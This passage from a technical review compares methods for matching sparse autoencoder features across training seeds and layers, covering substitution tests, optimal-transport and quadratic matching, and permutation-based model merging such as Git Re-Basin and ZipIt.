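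The passes were concentrated in certain features. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with their partners in all four other SAEs. If each pair had passed independently with a probability of 12%, the expected number would have been less than one. Karl Li ranked each SAE's features by their lowest cosine across seeds and took as many from the top as had passed with all four partners. The two sets differed by at most three features. Cosines therefore rank features well, even though 0.7 is too low a threshold for this test.

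Gerasimov and colleagues tested recurring features as a set. They pooled the features of several GPT-2 SAEs, removed near-copies, and built new SAEs of the usual size from the features that reappeared most often under best match. After brief further training, these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, while SAEs built from the rarest features did much worse. A large enough set of recurring features can therefore explain nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but this does not show that any single feature can replace its partner.

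### One partner or several

A feature may fail because the second SAE divides its job among several features. To test this, Karl Li replaced the single partner in two ways. The first method selected up to eight features from the second SAE one at a time, each time choosing the one that brought the sum of their contributions closest to the original feature's contribution. The second used ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features while penalising large weights.

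As the table shows, neither helped much. Adding up to eight features gained at most five passes in 2,560, and ridge regression gained 41 to 62, or about two percentage points. Among pairs with at least one cosine of 0.7 or below, at most 11 passed with ridge regression in any setting. For 86% to 95% of those pairs, the search found no feature that came closer to the original contribution than using none.

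As in the months example, a sum can rebuild a broad feature from narrow ones, but not a narrow feature from a broad one. This limit matters less here because Karl Li matched every SAE with every other in both directions. If clean splits were common, many broad features would have passed as sums when matched against the SAE with the narrow ones. Few did, so such splits probably explain few of the failures.

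Gerasimov and colleagues found shared subspaces, but shared directions don't guarantee matching activations. A feature's coefficient changes from token to token, so even if its direction is a fixed weighted sum of another SAE's directions, the other SAE's features can reproduce it only if they are active on the right tokens.

The study does not directly compare best match with optimal assignment on decoder cosines. The closest comparison is in the setting Karl Li used to develop the test, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features. The search there could pair each feature with whichever single feature best reproduced its contribution, even one already paired with another feature. This is best match with a different similarity measure, and 40.5% of pairs passed, the same share as with the Hungarian partners. With the bound raised to 0.5, the shares were 46.4% and 46.3%, respectively. Competition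 for partners therefore seems to have had little effect on how many features had a working replacement.

### Predicting which partners will work

Running the later layers for every removal takes a lot of compute, so Karl Li also tried to predict the outcomes. A rule based on cosines worked best with thresholds of 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder, both fitted in the development setting. It was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in the three test settings. A second rule, which applied the same bound of 0.25 to the error at the edited layer, was wrong for 23 to 34. Karl Li added this rule after seeing the results, but it also made fewer errors than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features.

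Computing the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair at DINOv2 layer 6, compared with 1.08 seconds for the full test. But the layer error can miss differences that later layers amplify. One pair had an error of only 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on a third set of images. Researchers who plan to edit a model through a matched feature would need the full test to catch such cases.

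### Partners in different layers

Matching features across layers is harder because each SAE takes different activations as input. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) therefore compare the contexts in which features are active. They represent each feature by the tokens that activate it most, weighted by how strongly each token activates it. To compare two features, they take the model's activations at both sets of tokens from the same layer. The distance between the features is the smallest total cost of moving one weighted set of activations onto the other.

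This method applies optimal transport to the tokens behind each pair of features, whereas soft matching uses it to pair the features themselves. After computing all the distances, the method pairs the features by best match.

Cao and colleagues sampled 100 features for each pair of layers. A language model captioned each feature and its partner, then judged whether the two captions were similar. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged similar for their method and for two earlier methods that compare decoder directions, Feature Flow (by cosine similarity) and SAE Match (by Euclidean distance).

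| Model and layers | Optimal-transport distance | Feature Flow | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

The advantage is large on Gemma and small on GPT-2. This may be because the GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, which each layer adds to, while the Gemma SAEs read the separate output of each feedforward block. Directions may therefore carry over better between layers in GPT-2.

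Cao and colleagues also replaced features with their partners in the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the language model then predicted text. The methods barely differed. For Gemma layers 12 and 13, the model's loss was 2.74784 with the optimal-transport partners, 2.74774 with Feature Flow and 2.74781 with SAE Match. The method with almost three times as many similar captions as Feature Flow had a very slightly higher loss.

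This could mean that similar captions are a poor guide to function, or that the substitution test is too insensitive to detect bad partners. The second explanation seems more likely on Gemma, because even the worst method gave nearly the same result (2.74804). A single feature has little effect on the total loss, so substituting a useless partner may barely change it. Karl Li's test avoids this problem by dividing the error by the size of the original feature's effect.

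Judging matches by captions favours the optimal-transport method, because captions describe the text that activates a feature, which is also what the method's distance compares. Cao and colleagues ran a further experiment that depended less on captions. They took features that respond to additions of two single-digit numbers, such as a feature active whenever the first number is 5, and plotted each feature's activation over all 100 sums. Volunteers who did not know which method had chosen each partner preferred the optimal-transport matches. All these features came from one layer, so the method's advantage does not come only from the difficulty of comparing directions between layers.

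Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimated best match is the true one if every estimated distance is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value and the nearest feature is closer than the second nearest by more than $2\varepsilon$. A smaller gap can be harmless, though. When the two nearest features are near-copies of each other, the choice between them may be unstable even if either would work.

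The anonymous 2026 submission *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, compares cosine and optimal-transport matchers by both ablation and substitution. To measure the effect of the pairing rule, such a comparison has to keep the similarity measure fixed and change only whether features can share partners.

### Matching the relations between features

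All the rules so far score each pair separately. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, instead look for a one-to-one pairing that preserves the relations among features within each dictionary. If two features are close together in one dictionary, their partners should be close together in the other, so that clusters map to clusters.

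Let $x_i$ be the feature directions of one dictionary and $y_j$ those of the other. The method looks for the permutation $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i,k} (x_i \cdot x_k)\,(y_{\pi(i)} \cdot y_{\pi(k)}).$$

This is a quadratic assignment problem, because each term depends on two pairs at once. The formula compares features only within the same dictionary, so rotating either dictionary doesn't change the score, and the method can be used even when the two sides have different coordinates. But the pairing then depends entirely on differences in how the features within each dictionary relate to each other. If the features in each dictionary are all at right angles and have length one, every permutation has the same score, so the score can't be used to identify the correct pairing.

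Finding the best permutation is also much harder than in the ordinary assignment problem. Kurochkin and colleagues approximate it by starting with each feature's weight spread evenly over all possible partners. They repeatedly solve an ordinary assignment problem to find a direction of improvement and move the weights that way, then round the result to a permutation.

They applied quadratic matching to artificial data with groups of correlated features and SAEs with 256 features each. After matching, they scored how closely the relations among the SAE's features matched the true correlations, with 1 meaning identical structure. Their own SAE design averaged between 0.17 and 0.30, depending on its settings, compared with 0.12 for a TopK SAE. This supports the new design, but it doesn't show how quadratic matching compares with the Hungarian algorithm, for which they give no results on the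 same SAEs.

### Merging two networks requires a permutation

Model merging requires one-to-one assignment. Researchers merge two networks of the same shape, A and B, by averaging their weights, which can produce one network that combines what both have learned. Because the order of units is arbitrary, they first have to reorder B's units to line up with A's without changing what B computes, and a reordering uses each unit exactly once.

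Rearranging B's layer by best match can change B's function. Suppose each position in the rearranged layer takes the unit of B that best matches A's unit there. A hub then appears several times, which does no harm if the next layer divides the hub's outgoing weights among the copies. But any unit of B that isn't the best match for any unit of A is lost, and the next layer cannot recover it unless it is a weighted sum of the units that remain. B2 would be lost in the three-by-three example, as would 37% of B's units with independent noise and layers of equal width. A permutation keeps every unit exactly once, so B's function stays the same.

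*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) made this approach widely known. One of its methods uses only the weights. If $W_\ell^A$ and $W_\ell^B$ are the weights of layer $\ell$ in the two networks, it looks for permutations $P_\ell$ that maximise

$$\sum_\ell \left\langle W_\ell^A,\; P_\ell W_\ell^B P_{\ell-1}^\top \right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The inputs and outputs of the whole network keep their order. Rearranging one layer changes the best arrangement of the next, so, as in quadratic assignment, the pairs cannot be scored separately. The method fixes every layer except one, solves that layer with the Hungarian algorithm, and repeats this for each layer until nothing improves.

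Ainsworth and colleagues aligned the units of two wide ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10 and found essentially no loss barrier on the straight line between the two sets of weights. Narrower networks still had a barrier.

A strict permutation works less well when the networks have learned different things. If A can recognise dogs and B can recognise vehicles, many units have no counterpart, and averaging forced pairs damages both. *ZipIt!* (Stoica, Bolya and colleagues, 2023) therefore also lets units within the same network merge. It pools the units of both networks and greedily pairs the most correlated ones, so two near-copies in A can merge and leave room for a unit that only B has. It can also stop merging partway through the network and keep the later layers separate. The two changes together improved results by 20% to 60% over earlier methods, but that figure does not isolate the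 benefit of merging units within a network.

Optimal transport also loosens the one-to-one rule by letting a unit of the merged network average several units of network B. Suvorikova and colleagues list optimal transport among the standard tools for merging models.

Some tasks do not require unit pairs. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares transformers that differ only in random seed. About 98% of their SAE features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5. However, the two networks' activations appeared to differ by a random rotation, and an SAE trained on one network worked on the other's activations only after a rotation aligned them. Such a difference would normally reduce the cosines to chance, so the high match rate was presumably measured after alignment. If so, it shows that the features correspond after alignment, but not that either SAE can be used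 unchanged on the other network.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* describes a method that learns a map from one model's activations to another's and uses it to transfer whole SAEs. Training an SAE on a larger model took up to 50% less compute when it started from one transferred from a smaller model. Probes, which read information from activations, and steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour, also worked well after transfer. But none of these uses required pairing individual units across the models.
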